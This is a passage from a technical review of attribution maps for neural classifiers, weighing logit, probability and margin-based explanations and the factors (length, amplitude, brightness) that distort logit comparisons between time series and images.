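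The evidence for the density explanation is mixed. The ordinary ResNet gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit model of the data was poor. The gradient penalty also beat score matching in a test of the images that each network generates for a class, although it is not designed to match the data's density. An independent classifier recognised 80% of the gradient-penalised network's images, 73% of the score-matched network's and 59% of the ordinary network's. Smoother gradients may therefore explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would match the data's density.

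They advise against using logit gradients in general, and recommend that perturbation tests measure probabilities or accuracy. The case for giving up logit maps depends on how large the common term is in unedited networks.

### Does ordinary training produce a common term?

Lerma and Lucas think the problem could conceivably arise unintentionally. In their companion paper on the choice of score, they note that two training runs could produce the same probabilities but very different logit gradients, though they give no example.

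In a network with a linear last layer, the training rule helps determine the term common to all logits. Each weight can be written as w_c,k = m_k + d_c,k, where m_k is the average over classes and d_c,k is the deviation for class c. The averages add Σ_k m_k · a_k to every logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_c,k is (p_c − y_c) · a_k, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves m_k at its random starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes m_k because no loss gradient counteracts the shrinkage.

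Adam, a widely used training algorithm, behaves differently because it divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) explains the effect for language models, whose classes are the possible next words or word parts. Suppose three classes have averaged gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to zero, and their measures of size are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing gives 1, −0.5 and −1, which sum to −0.5, so the average weight moves. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links this drift to growing logits in language models and finds that higher learning rates and longer training amplify the growth.

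So an ordinary training run can create a common term. Language models are an extreme case, because some words are far more frequent than others and their gradients differ in size as a result. With two classes, as in GunPoint, the gradients are exact opposites, so Adam divides both by the same number and the average weight doesn't drift. Problems with several classes of similar size probably fall somewhere in between. This reasoning covers only the last layer's weights. Earlier layers can also learn features that raise all the logits.

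Measurements on image classifiers suggest that the common term is usually small. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares ordinary Grad-CAM with a version that explains the target logit minus the mean of its rivals. A large common term would make the two maps differ. After the maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their mean squared difference was below 0.001 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four standard networks. Subtracting only the highest rival logit produced differences of 0.03 to 0.09. Rescaling can hide a common term spread evenly over the picture, but not one concentrated in a corner.

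In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested a network that recognises 200 bird species and also found that subtracting the mean logit barely changed the maps. They attribute this to each rival class having very little weight in the mean. That explains why features specific to individual classes average out, but averaging would not shrink a term shared by all 200 classes. Subtracting a large shared term would have changed the maps, so their result is further evidence that the term was small.

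Piland and colleagues fine-tuned the four ImageNet networks for one epoch to deliberately push the networks' maps towards the edges of the image. The mean squared change in the maps was as follows.

| Network | Grad-CAM on the logit | Grad-CAM on the logit minus the mean rival |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.111 | 0.115 |

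Subtracting the mean substantially protected three networks but did not protect ConvNeXt. Unlike the edit to VGG19, fine-tuning can also change how a network classifies, so some of the remaining change may reflect a real change in classification.

Nobody appears to have measured the common term in a time-series classifier. In a network with global average pooling, one could easily measure it by averaging the class activation maps over all classes and comparing the result with the target class's map.

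### Probabilities, log-probabilities and centred logits

Explaining the probability removes any common term, but the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Log-probabilities look like a remedy, and Lerma and Lucas suggest them as a third option. The formulas show how far they help. Let

D_i = ∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_{k≠c} α_k · ∂z_k/∂x_i, where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

This is the target logit's gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients, with the most probable rivals counting most. The gradients of three possible outputs are then

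- probability: p_c · (1 − p_c) · D_i
- log-probability: (1 − p_c) · D_i
- log-odds: D_i

The probability, log-probability and log-odds of the target class do not depend on a term added equally to every logit. At a probability of 0.999, the factor in front of D_i is about 0.001 for both the probability and the log-probability. At a probability of 0.01, it is 0.0099 for the probability and 0.99 for the log-probability. Log-probabilities therefore help when the target class is unlikely, but not when the network is confident in it. The log-odds, ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)), avoid saturation at both high and low probabilities.

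For a gradient map of a single series, the factor is the same at every time step, so all three outputs rank the steps identically. The factor also cancels in Grad-CAM once the map is rescaled. Saturation matters when comparing maps between series. It can also cause numerical problems when the logit margin exceeds about 17, because 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the target logit's own part of the gradient becomes zero.

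The factor also matters for methods that combine gradients from several inputs, because it varies between inputs. Consistent with this, Lerma and Lucas found in preliminary tests that probabilities and log-probabilities gave nearly identical pictures with Grad-CAM but different ones with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input.

Methods based on differences in output can saturate too. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an output that applies a sigmoid, the two-class form of softmax, to x_1 + x_2. When x_1 is 100 and x_2 is 0, x_1 contributes 0.5 to the probability. When both are 100, each contributes only 0.25. The contribution of x_1 to the score before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases.

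Shrikumar and colleagues therefore kept the logit but subtracted the average over classes from the last layer's weights. For class activation maps, this means subtracting the average class map from each class's map. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove for image classifiers that adding the same map to every class map changes neither the predictions nor the centred maps. The centred logit also still splits exactly over time, unlike probabilities and log-odds. Centring is a sensible default for maps built from the logit because it takes almost no extra computation.

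A centred logit still doesn't determine how sure the network is. Centred logits of (2, 2, −4) and (2, −1, −1) give the first class the same score, but its probability is 0.50 in one case and 0.91 in the other. The mean counts an implausible class as much as a close competitor, so with many classes it says little about a close decision. (With only two classes, the centred logit is half the margin over the rival.)

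*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a study of vision models, reports that centring sometimes helped maps point to the right object but could also introduce prominent negative regions where a competing class had evidence. The study sets these negative values to zero, which makes the map cleaner but hides the evidence for the other class.

### Which output suits which method?

Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that integrate gradients along a path. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), the largest direct comparison, found the opposite. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, called a trigger, so the cause of the prediction was known. They replaced the pixels that an attribution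 map ranked highest with pixels from the clean image and checked how often the network still predicted the chosen class. They also measured how much of the trigger the map highlighted.

The benchmark covers nine attribution methods and three datasets, with these results for the choice of output:

| Family | Better output |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which use a layer's activations | Probability |
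| Integrated gradients and three related methods | Logit |
| Plain gradients and two related methods | Varies, though logits located the trigger better |

The formulas above help explain why Grad-CAM did no worse on probabilities, since the vanishing factor cancels in a map of one image. Integrated gradients may do worse on probabilities because most of the change in probability happens early in the path. If the margin between two classes rises steadily from 0 to 10, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and 90% of that rise happens in the first 29% of the path. The map then mostly reflects gradients near the reference input rather than near the real one.

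Yang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence about ordinary networks than Lerma and Lucas's recommendation, which rests on theory and a few pictures. The measurements don't show that logits are safe after an edit like the one to VGG19, because the planted triggers favour one class rather than shifting every logit equally. In the benchmark, the choice of output also matters less when there are more classes, but this pattern is uncertain because there are only three datasets and they differ in other ways too.

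Eriksson and colleagues' results agree with the benchmark on Grad-CAM. They selected bird photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive. They then measured the probability of each of the two most likely species relative to the other's. Before blurring, the less likely species averaged 0.288. Keeping only the regions that supported it raised this to 0.461 with logit maps and 0.759 with probability maps. The test measures a preference between two classes, which is what a probability map describes, so it does not show that logit maps are worse at finding everything that counts towards a class.

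Oh and Noh keep the original softmax for prediction but replace it for explanation. They copy the network's final layers, train the copy to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and draw the maps from the copy's scores, keeping only positive weights. These scores can't contain an arbitrary common term, because raising all of them would raise every class's probability and increase the loss.

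They tested the maps by multiplying each image by its map and measuring the average percentage drop in the predicted class's score, where a smaller drop is better. With class activation maps on ResNet-50, the drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% on birds and from 48.9% to 3.8% on cars. On VGG-16, it shrank from 45.4% to 37.2% on birds but grew from 31.5% to 43.6% on cars. Their discussion of the exceptions omits the VGG-16 result on cars. A broader map removes less of the image, which can reduce the drop without making the explanation more accurate.

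Object location improved less consistently. The share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a good box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but fell by just under one percentage point on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. For plain class activation maps, the gains were 0.01, 1.75 and 1.95 points on the three networks. The near-zero gain on VGG-16 suggests that softmax had not distorted that network's maps much. A more basic objection to the method is that the new final layers have their own weights, so their maps explain a second classifier, which shares the original's features but may rely on them differently.

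## Evidence that two classes share

Adding the same term to every logit changes no prediction, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Evidence that raises only two logits, by the same amount, helps both classes against all the others but does not affect the choice between the two. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025), a paper on image classifiers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces a common complaint about attribution maps to such shared evidence. The maps often highlight irrelevant regions along with important ones, and the paper argues that a main cause is explaining one logit on its own.

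For example, suppose a network computes each class's logit by averaging its per-step scores, with no biases. A series with two time steps gets the scores (6, 3) for class A and (6, 0) for class B, so the logits are 4.5 and 3. The first step has the highest score in A's map, but it supports B just as much. Subtracting B's map from A's gives the map of the logit margin, (0, 3), which is nonzero only at the second step, where the classes differ.

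Setting the first step's scores to zero lowers A's logit from 4.5 to 1.5, but B's logit also falls by 3, so A's probability stays at 0.818. Setting the second step's scores to zero lowers A's logit only to 3, but A's probability falls to 0.5. A's own map would therefore score better on a perturbation test that measures the logit, and the margin map would score better on one that measures the probability.

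The same subtraction works for plain gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients, as long as both maps use the same replacement values or reference input. In each case, the difference between two logit maps equals the map of the margin, so a contrastive explanation requires one extra map.

### How the rivals dropped out

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes an output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a value. As is usual, the starting values are the target class's score and zero for every other class, so the method explains the prediction "in isolation from other classes".

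*Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a paper on classifying tumours from mass spectrometry data, recommends using logits because the gradients of probabilities vanish when the classifier is confident. Switching to a single logit avoids this problem but loses the comparison with the rival class, which the margin between the two logits would keep.

Samek and colleagues show what this can change. They apply LRP to a photograph that contains a passenger car and a locomotive, and explain the class "passenger car". When they explain the unnormalised score, both vehicles count in favour of the class. When they explain the log-likelihood ratio, which is the log-odds of the class, the locomotive counts against it. To apply LRP to the log-odds, they rewrite them as two extra network layers. One layer computes the margin over each rival, and the other combines the margins:

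ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = −ln Σ_{k≠c} exp(−(z_c − z_k))

The right-hand side is a soft minimum of the margins, so it stays close to the smallest one. For margins of 1.5 and 4.5, it is 1.45. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the strongest rival, which here is "locomotive".

Both maps can be correct. Locomotives and passenger cars often appear together, so a network may learn to treat one as evidence for the other. If the locomotive added 2 to the logit for the target class, "passenger car", and 5 to the logit for "locomotive", it would raise the target's logit but reduce its margin over "locomotive" by 3.

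### Comparing the classes at each location

Walter and colleagues don't subtract maps. The first version of their paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), calls the method VAR and describes three steps:

1. Choose a set K of classes and compute an ordinary attribution map H_c for each of them.
2. At each location i, apply a softmax across the classes: M_c(i) = exp(H_c(i)/0.1) / Σ_{k∈K} exp(H_k(i)/0.1). This gives class c's share of the evidence there.
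3. Multiply H_c(i) by M_c(i). Set the result to zero unless M_c(i) exceeds an even split, 1/|K|, by more than 0.01.

When VAR is applied to the raw scores in the example, A's share at the first step is 0.5. This is no more than an even split between two classes, so VAR sets the step to zero. At the second step, A's share is almost 1. The final map is (0, 3), the same as the margin map.

Adding a class C with scores of (0, 0) changes the map to (3, 3). A's share at the first step is still 0.5, but an even split is now a third, so the step keeps half its value. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage over subtraction, because VAR can keep evidence that a few related classes share while removing evidence that most classes share.

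VAR and the margin can still rank different steps as most important. If B's score at the first step were 5 instead of 6, the margin map would be (1, 3), but VAR, comparing A with B, would give about (6, 3). Dividing by 0.1 turns A's small lead at the first step into a share of nearly 1, so the step keeps nearly all of its original value. VAR shows where a class is ahead but not by how much, and its values don't add up to the margin.

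### What the image tests found

The main test is a grid-pointing game. The researchers arranged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, into 12,500 two-by-two grids. For each of the four classes in a grid, they measured the share of the map's positive total that fell in that class's quadrant. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches.

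| Method | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with VAR | Transformer, alone | Transformer, with VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, improved the most, which suggests that its original maps differed little between classes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The 2026 version extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and seven architectures, with improvements of up to a factor of two.

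The grid suits VAR unusually well because the researchers set K to the four classes in it, which gave VAR information about the rest of the picture that the ordinary methods lacked. The first version also compares each method only with and without VAR. Subtracting the average map of the other three classes would use the same information, so the test doesn't show whether the softmax works better than subtraction.

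The gains were much smaller on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects. On ResNet-50, the share of the map inside the object rose by 0.04 on average. Grad-CAM's share rose from 0.15 to 0.18 on ResNet-50 but fell from 0.12 to 0.10 on DenseNet.

Walter and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which starts with a blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the original prediction returns. VAR improved the scores on ResNet-50 by 0.01 or 0.02. On the transformer it left them unchanged or lowered them, and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it lowered Guided Grad-CAM's accuracy-based score from 0.81 to 0.53. They explain that a map scores better on insertion tests when it covers the whole object, while VAR highlights distinguishing parts, such as the handle of a mug.

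That may be part of the reason, but shared evidence can also strongly affect the probability when there are many classes. The table extends the two-step example with classes that get no evidence from either step.

| Rivals of class A | Probability of A | Without step 1 | Without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| B and one other class | 0.810 | 0.691 | 0.488 |
| B and 20 other classes | 0.692 | 0.176 | 0.334 |

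When B is the only other class, the shared step has no effect on the probability of A. With 20 more classes, removing the shared step lowers that probability more than removing the step that separates A from B, because the shared step puts A and B ahead of the other classes. A map that omits it explains why A scores higher than B but leaves out most of the reason A has a high probability.

Another test also favoured VAR. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output. Maps that reflect what the network has learned should change as a result, and adding VAR made the maps change more with all five methods.

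### Does the map change with the class?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, test whether a map depends on the class it is supposed to explain. For each image, they draw one map for the most probable class and another for the runner-up, and calculate how much the top 5% of pixels in each map overlap. A method passes on a network if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below half.

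The test began with 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network and included only those that the network classified correctly. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt. On ResNet, the only one of the five existing methods to pass was Score-CAM, which weights features by their effect on the score when used as masks.

The result also depends on the layer. Every method passed at DenseNet's final convolution, which has fewer than 20 active channels for most classes. Grad-CAM and three other methods failed at the normalisation layer just before pooling, where nearly all channels are active. Class activation maps use the features that enter the pooling step, so they may fail too.

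Their own method, also called CASE, uses the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It averages the gradients of those classes' logits, γ̄, and removes the part of the target's gradient γ that points in the same direction:

γ′ = γ − (γ · γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) · γ̄

CASE then multiplies γ′ by the layer's activations and keeps the positive values to produce the map. If the target's gradient is (6, 3) and the rival's is (6, 0), γ′ is (0, 3), which matches the margin. But a rival gradient of (3, 0) or (12, 0) also gives (0, 3). With equal activations, the first step favours the target by 3 when the rival's gradient is (3, 0) and favours the rival by 6 when it is (12, 0), but CASE scores that step 0 in both cases, as it would a tie.

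CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, as expected of a method that removes what the classes have in common. It did less well when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet, the average fall was 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, but the difference was not significant. On VGG, it was 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

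A map that fails the overlap test may still be correct, because the runner-up is often a similar class. Two species of shark, for example, may share most of their evidence. If a map is meant to show everything that supports a class, the maps for the top class and the runner-up should overlap in such cases. The test is more useful for detecting maps that can't explain a choice between two classes.

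### The answer depends on the rival

A margin map shows what favors one class over another, but not what supports either class on its own. A margin of zero at one time step may mean strong evidence for both classes, as when both score 6, or no evidence for either. A positive margin may come entirely from evidence against the rival class.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, deal with this by showing the two parts of the margin separately. They divide an image classifier's features for a class into ten recurring patterns, called concepts, and use integrated gradients to measure how much each concept contributes to the target's logit and to the rival's. They report both contributions and the difference.

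One example compares the target class "beagle" with two rivals. When the rival is an English foxhound, a similar dog that the network often confuses with a beagle, several concepts raise both logits, so their effects largely cancel. One concept from the beagle images favours the foxhound. More of the concepts clearly favour the beagle when the rival is a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often. The network, target class and concepts are the same in both comparisons, so the explanations differ because of the rival.

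Visser and colleagues also removed concepts and measured the change in the margin for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two concepts their method ranked highest changed the margin more than removing two random concepts. The method's advantage over a ranking for the target class alone was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class.

The natural rival to compare with the target class is the runner-up when the decision is close, and the true class when the prediction is known to be wrong. When there are several close competitors, the comparison can use an average of all rivals weighted by their probabilities. A gradient map of the target class's probability already uses this weighted average. Comparing the target with an unweighted average of many rivals barely changes the logit map, as noted earlier.

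Eriksson and colleagues compared these choices on nine ImageNet networks by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction given by a gradient map. Shifts based on maps of the logit, or of the logit minus an unweighted contrast, mainly raised the target logit. Shifts based on maps that used the runner-up or the weighted average raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Each kind of map was good for changing the output it described, which is a reason to decide which output to explain before choosing a map.

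A dataset with two classes, such as GunPoint, has only one possible rival to the target class. The choice of rival matters for time series with several classes, where much less evidence is available.

### DEMUX and the gap in time-series tests

*Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2022) raised the problem for time series four years before Walter and colleagues' ICML paper. Doddaiah and colleagues observed that existing methods explained each class separately, so the map of a heartbeat classified as a heart attack could highlight stretches that the network also used for other classes. They proposed DEMUX, which learns the maps for all classes together.

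DEMUX assigns each class a value θ between −1 and 1 at every time step. It uses these values to mix the original series with replacement readings from other series in the dataset, runs the mixed series through the classifier and adjusts θ by gradient descent. The replacements come from groups of series that are either similar to the original or very different from it. Five goals guide the adjustment:

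- The map for the predicted class should preserve the classifier's original probabilities.
- The map for each other class should raise that class's probability.
- Most values should be close to zero.
- Neighbouring time steps should have similar values.
- Steps that are important to several classes should count less for the predicted class, with more probable rivals having more influence.

The last goal makes the method contrastive, but the published formula doesn't quite match it. If the formula is applied separately at each step, with two classes, the penalty is proportional to (θ_z − |θ_z − p_i · θ_i|)², where z is the predicted class and i is the rival. When both values are positive and θ_z is larger than p_i · θ_i, this equals (p_i · θ_i)². Reducing the penalty then shrinks the rival's value without changing the predicted class's value. The two maps would overlap less even if the predicted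 class's map still highlighted shared evidence.

Doddaiah and colleagues compared DEMUX with nine methods on five datasets. They explained a three-layer network called FCN and a small recurrent network. For their main score, they inserted the highest-ranked readings into a replacement series and calculated the area under the resulting probability curve. They then subtracted the area obtained by deleting those readings from the original series. A higher score is better, and the maximum is 1.

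| Dataset | Classes | FCN: DEMUX | FCN: best other method | Recurrent: DEMUX | Recurrent: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| PLANE | 7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| TRACE | 4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| ACSF1 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MEAT | 3 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

DEMUX scored highest in eight of the ten comparisons, including a tie with SHAP, but several of its leads were small. It scored far below SHAP on TRACE with the recurrent network. The test may also favour DEMUX, because the test replaces deleted readings with the centre of the most different group of series, and DEMUX trains with replacements from such groups.

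A separate score measured how much the maps for different classes overlapped. DEMUX's overlap was always below 10%, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each series, had overlaps of 18% to 38%. But low overlap is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a nearly empty map overlaps with almost nothing. Dynamask, another method that learns which readings to replace, had less overlap than DEMUX in six of the ten comparisons, but its insertion and deletion scores were usually much worse.

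One published example of DEMUX uses a spectrum from the MEAT dataset. The recurrent network gave chicken a probability of 88%, pork 11% and turkey 1%. DEMUX highlighted three stretches for chicken, none of which overlapped with its map for turkey. The figure omits pork, the closer competitor, so readers can't see what separated chicken from pork.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested margin-based maps on time series. In their 2026 comparison of attribution methods, Pandey and colleagues still measure changes in only the predicted class's logit. DEMUX is the closest precedent, but it needs 5,000 rounds of optimisation to explain each series, and its evaluation didn't include the simple difference between two logit maps.

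In Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' maps of the MEAT data, the fully convolutional network highlighted the same bump for pork and turkey. Subtracting one class's map from the other's would show whether the bump contributed more to one class or equally to both. This subtraction takes almost no computation for a network with global average pooling.

A proper test would need series with two planted features at recorded locations, one that two classes share and one that separates them. The SeqComb datasets could be a starting point, because their classes depend on combinations of rising and falling stretches, and two combinations can share a stretch. If the rival class shares one of the target's two stretches, the margin map should rank the other first, and if the rival has neither, the map should highlight both.

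## Comparing logits between series in one network

Subtracting one class's map from another's compares two classes for one series. Logits can also be used to compare different series for one class, for example by ranking a thousand GunPoint recordings by their logit for "gun" and inspecting the highest. Using the same network for every recording avoids the problem of two networks having different logits but identical predictions. However, a term common to all of a recording's logits can still differ between recordings. If it is 3 for one recording and 0 for another, it raises the first one's target logit by 3 without changing its probabilities.

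The logit also depends on the length of a series, the size of its readings and other properties that may be unrelated to the class. A higher logit is good evidence of a stronger class feature only if the two series are alike in these respects.

### Length

In their SEA-Net paper, Rehman and Mondal point out two weaknesses of MILLET's conjunctive pooling. The attention weights don't have a fixed sum, but the method divides by the number of steps, so the logit's size can depend on the length of the series. And if most of the series is background, averaging dilutes the few steps that matter. They consider this particularly relevant to the UCR archive, where series range from 15 to 2,844 steps.

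Suppose a motif lasts 20 steps, each scoring 10 for the target class, and every other step scores 0. The scores add up to 200, so their average is 2 in a series of 100 steps and 0.2 in a series of 1,000. MILLET's attention can't prevent this, because even if it gives each motif step a weight of 1 and every other step a weight of 0, the total is still 200 and is still divided by the length of the series.

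Dilution also affects the decision. If the only rival class has a logit of 0, the target's probability falls from 0.88 in the short series to 0.55 in the long one. The higher logit therefore means that the network is more confident, but not that the motif is clearer.

One of Rehman and Mondal's alternatives applies a softmax to the attention over time, so that the weights sum to one. They call the resulting logit length-invariant. Another alternative, top-k pooling, averages only the highest-scoring tenth of the steps. The table shows what these rules do to the example.

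| Pooling | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all steps | 2 | 0.2 |
| Weights sum to one, motif steps weighted 20 times as much as background | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Weights sum to one, motif steps weighted 400 times as much | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Average of the top 10% of steps | 10 | 2 |
| Average of the top 20 steps | 10 | 10 |

Attention weights that sum to one make the logit independent of length only if the background gets no weight. If each motif step gets 20 times the weight of a background step, the motif has about 83% of the total weight in the short series but only 29% in the long one. Equal weights give the plain average again. Sharp attention greatly reduces the dependence on length, but the claim of length invariance is too strong.

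Top-k pooling has a similar limit because it keeps a fixed share of the steps. In the long series it keeps 100 steps, 80 of which are background. Keeping a fixed number of steps would solve the problem in this example, but it can create the opposite problem when background scores fluctuate, because a longer series has more chances of a high score. For independent standard normal scores, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2.

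The plain average is better when the evidence repeats. If every beat in a heart recording is abnormal, a recording ten times as long has ten times as many abnormal beats but the same average. With global average pooling, a reader can also recover the total, T · (z_c − b_c), which is the sum of the class activation map. In the motif example, this total is 200 for both series.

The range of series lengths in the UCR archive doesn't itself cause a problem for comparisons within one network, because each dataset has its own classes and its own network, and Rehman and Mondal assume a common length within each dataset. SmoothSubspace has the shortest series and Rock the longest, according to *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026).

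Length affects the comparison when one network receives recordings of different durations. Padding the short ones with zeros doesn't help, because the padding dilutes the motif just as background does. Stretching a 100-step series to 1,000 steps keeps the motif's share at 20% but makes the motif ten times as long, so a filter that spans 8 steps may no longer detect it.

### Amplitude

Consider a network made of convolutions, ReLUs, average pooling and a final linear layer, with no constants added anywhere. If we multiply the input by a positive number α, the first convolution's outputs are also multiplied by α, because they are weighted sums of the readings. The ReLU preserves this factor, since multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign:

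ReLU(αu) = α · ReLU(u)

Averages and weighted sums preserve it too, so it passes through every layer to the logit:

z_c(αx) = α · z_c(x)

Doubling the readings therefore doubles every logit and every margin. The predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities become more extreme. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Doubling the input raises it to 0.88, and multiplying the input by ten raises it to 0.99995. Converting the readings from metres to centimetres would multiply every logit by 100, even though the change of units adds no evidence.

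The class activation map doubles at every step along with the logit. The gradient map doesn't change. Differentiating both sides of the last equation with respect to x_i and dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same at αx as at x. Differentiating with respect to α instead, and setting α to 1, gives

z_c(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

In a network without constants, multiplying each reading by its gradient thus splits the logit exactly over the input readings.

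Most networks have constants, and these break the rule. When a reading rises from 2 to 4, ReLU(x − 1) rises from 1 to 3, ReLU(x + 1) rises from 3 to 5, and ReLU(5 − x) falls from 3 to 1. Doubling the input can therefore more than double a logit, less than double it or lower it, and it can change the predicted class. Batch normalisation doesn't correct for amplitude, because after training it uses stored averages and so multiplies and shifts every series by the same amounts. For very large readings, the constants become negligible and the logits again grow roughly in proportion to the input.

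The usual remedy is to standardise each series separately, which makes a series and a copy with doubled values identical inputs to the network. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) note in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that the UCR datasets are normalised this way. Differences in overall amplitude therefore can't explain differences between logits on those datasets.

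Standardising a series discards its original level and scale, which may be informative. The temperature records (20, 20, 21, 20) and (20, 20, 30, 20) both become (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58), so the network gives a one-degree spike and a ten-degree spike the same logits. This is desirable if the records come from sensors that differ in sensitivity, but not if the size of a spike distinguishes a fault from ordinary variation. Standardising also magnifies the noise in a nearly flat recording until it has the same standard deviation as a real signal.

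Standardising a series also makes each reading depend on all the others. If 100 readings alternate between 1 and −1 and a faulty value of 50 replaces one of them, the standardised swing between the other neighbouring readings falls from 2 to about 0.4. A motif elsewhere in the series would shrink by the same factor, and the logit for its class could fall even though the raw motif is unchanged.

Standardising can also partly offset dilution. Suppose the motif is a 20-step block of height 1 on a flat background. The standard deviation is 0.4 in a series of 100 steps and 0.14 in one of 1,000, so after standardising, the block stands 2.5 above the background in the first and 7.1 in the second. If each step's score is proportional to this height, the average falls by a factor of 3.5 rather than 10. The offset is smaller when noise accounts for most of the standard deviation.

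### Brightness, sharpness and their counterparts

Even with length and amplitude fixed, a logit can reflect general properties of the input. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from an image classifier's logits. The reconstructions preserved much of the colour, texture and background, none of which the classifier was trained to predict. They were better when the classifier was "robust", meaning trained on images altered to fool it, than when it was trained ordinarily.

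Adding the same constant to all of the robust classifier's logits mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructed image. Softmax cancels such a constant, so the training loss did not encourage the network to link it to the image's appearance. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the link to a bias in the training procedure.

They then tested it in the other direction. They multiplied the pixel values of each photograph by a brightness factor, computed the new logits and fitted the constant that best restored the old ones:

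original logits = logits after brightening + shift

For the robust network, the fitted shift rose with brightness. Because this shift has to be added back to the logits, brighter images had lower logits overall. For the ordinary network, the relationship was weaker, and the shift peaked and then fell as brightness increased.

Two photographs of the same object could therefore have different target logits partly because one is brighter. The experiment summarises the changes in 1,000 logits with a single constant, so it doesn't show how much of the change in any particular logit is common to all classes. Subtracting the mean logit removes whatever part of the change is common.

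Multiplying pixel values also tests the scaling rule. In a network without constants, doubling the brightness would double the logits, so multiplying them by 0.5 would restore their original values. Teterwak and colleagues also fitted such a factor. For the robust network, it rose with brightness near the original setting, whereas under the rule it should fall. The rule therefore poorly predicts how that network responds to moderate changes in brightness.

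Standardised time series have no counterpart to overall brightness, but they still differ in noise and smoothness, and may differ in how much time they spend near particular values. Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn to associate a constant value such as zero with one class. If so, a long stretch near zero, the mean of a standardised series, could raise that class's logit even without the class's usual feature. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from replacing readings and finding that the effect on probabilities differed between classes. A more direct test would be to smooth each test series slightly, or add noise to it, and fit a shift as in the brightness experiment.

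### Large logits as a sign of a familiar input

There is also a case for taking the size of a logit seriously. A classifier always chooses one of its classes, even for an input unlike anything in its training data, so researchers look for scores that give a warning. The field is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes two such scores based on logits. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the largest logit in 2019, and Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. In its simplest form, the energy score is −L, where

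L(x) = ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

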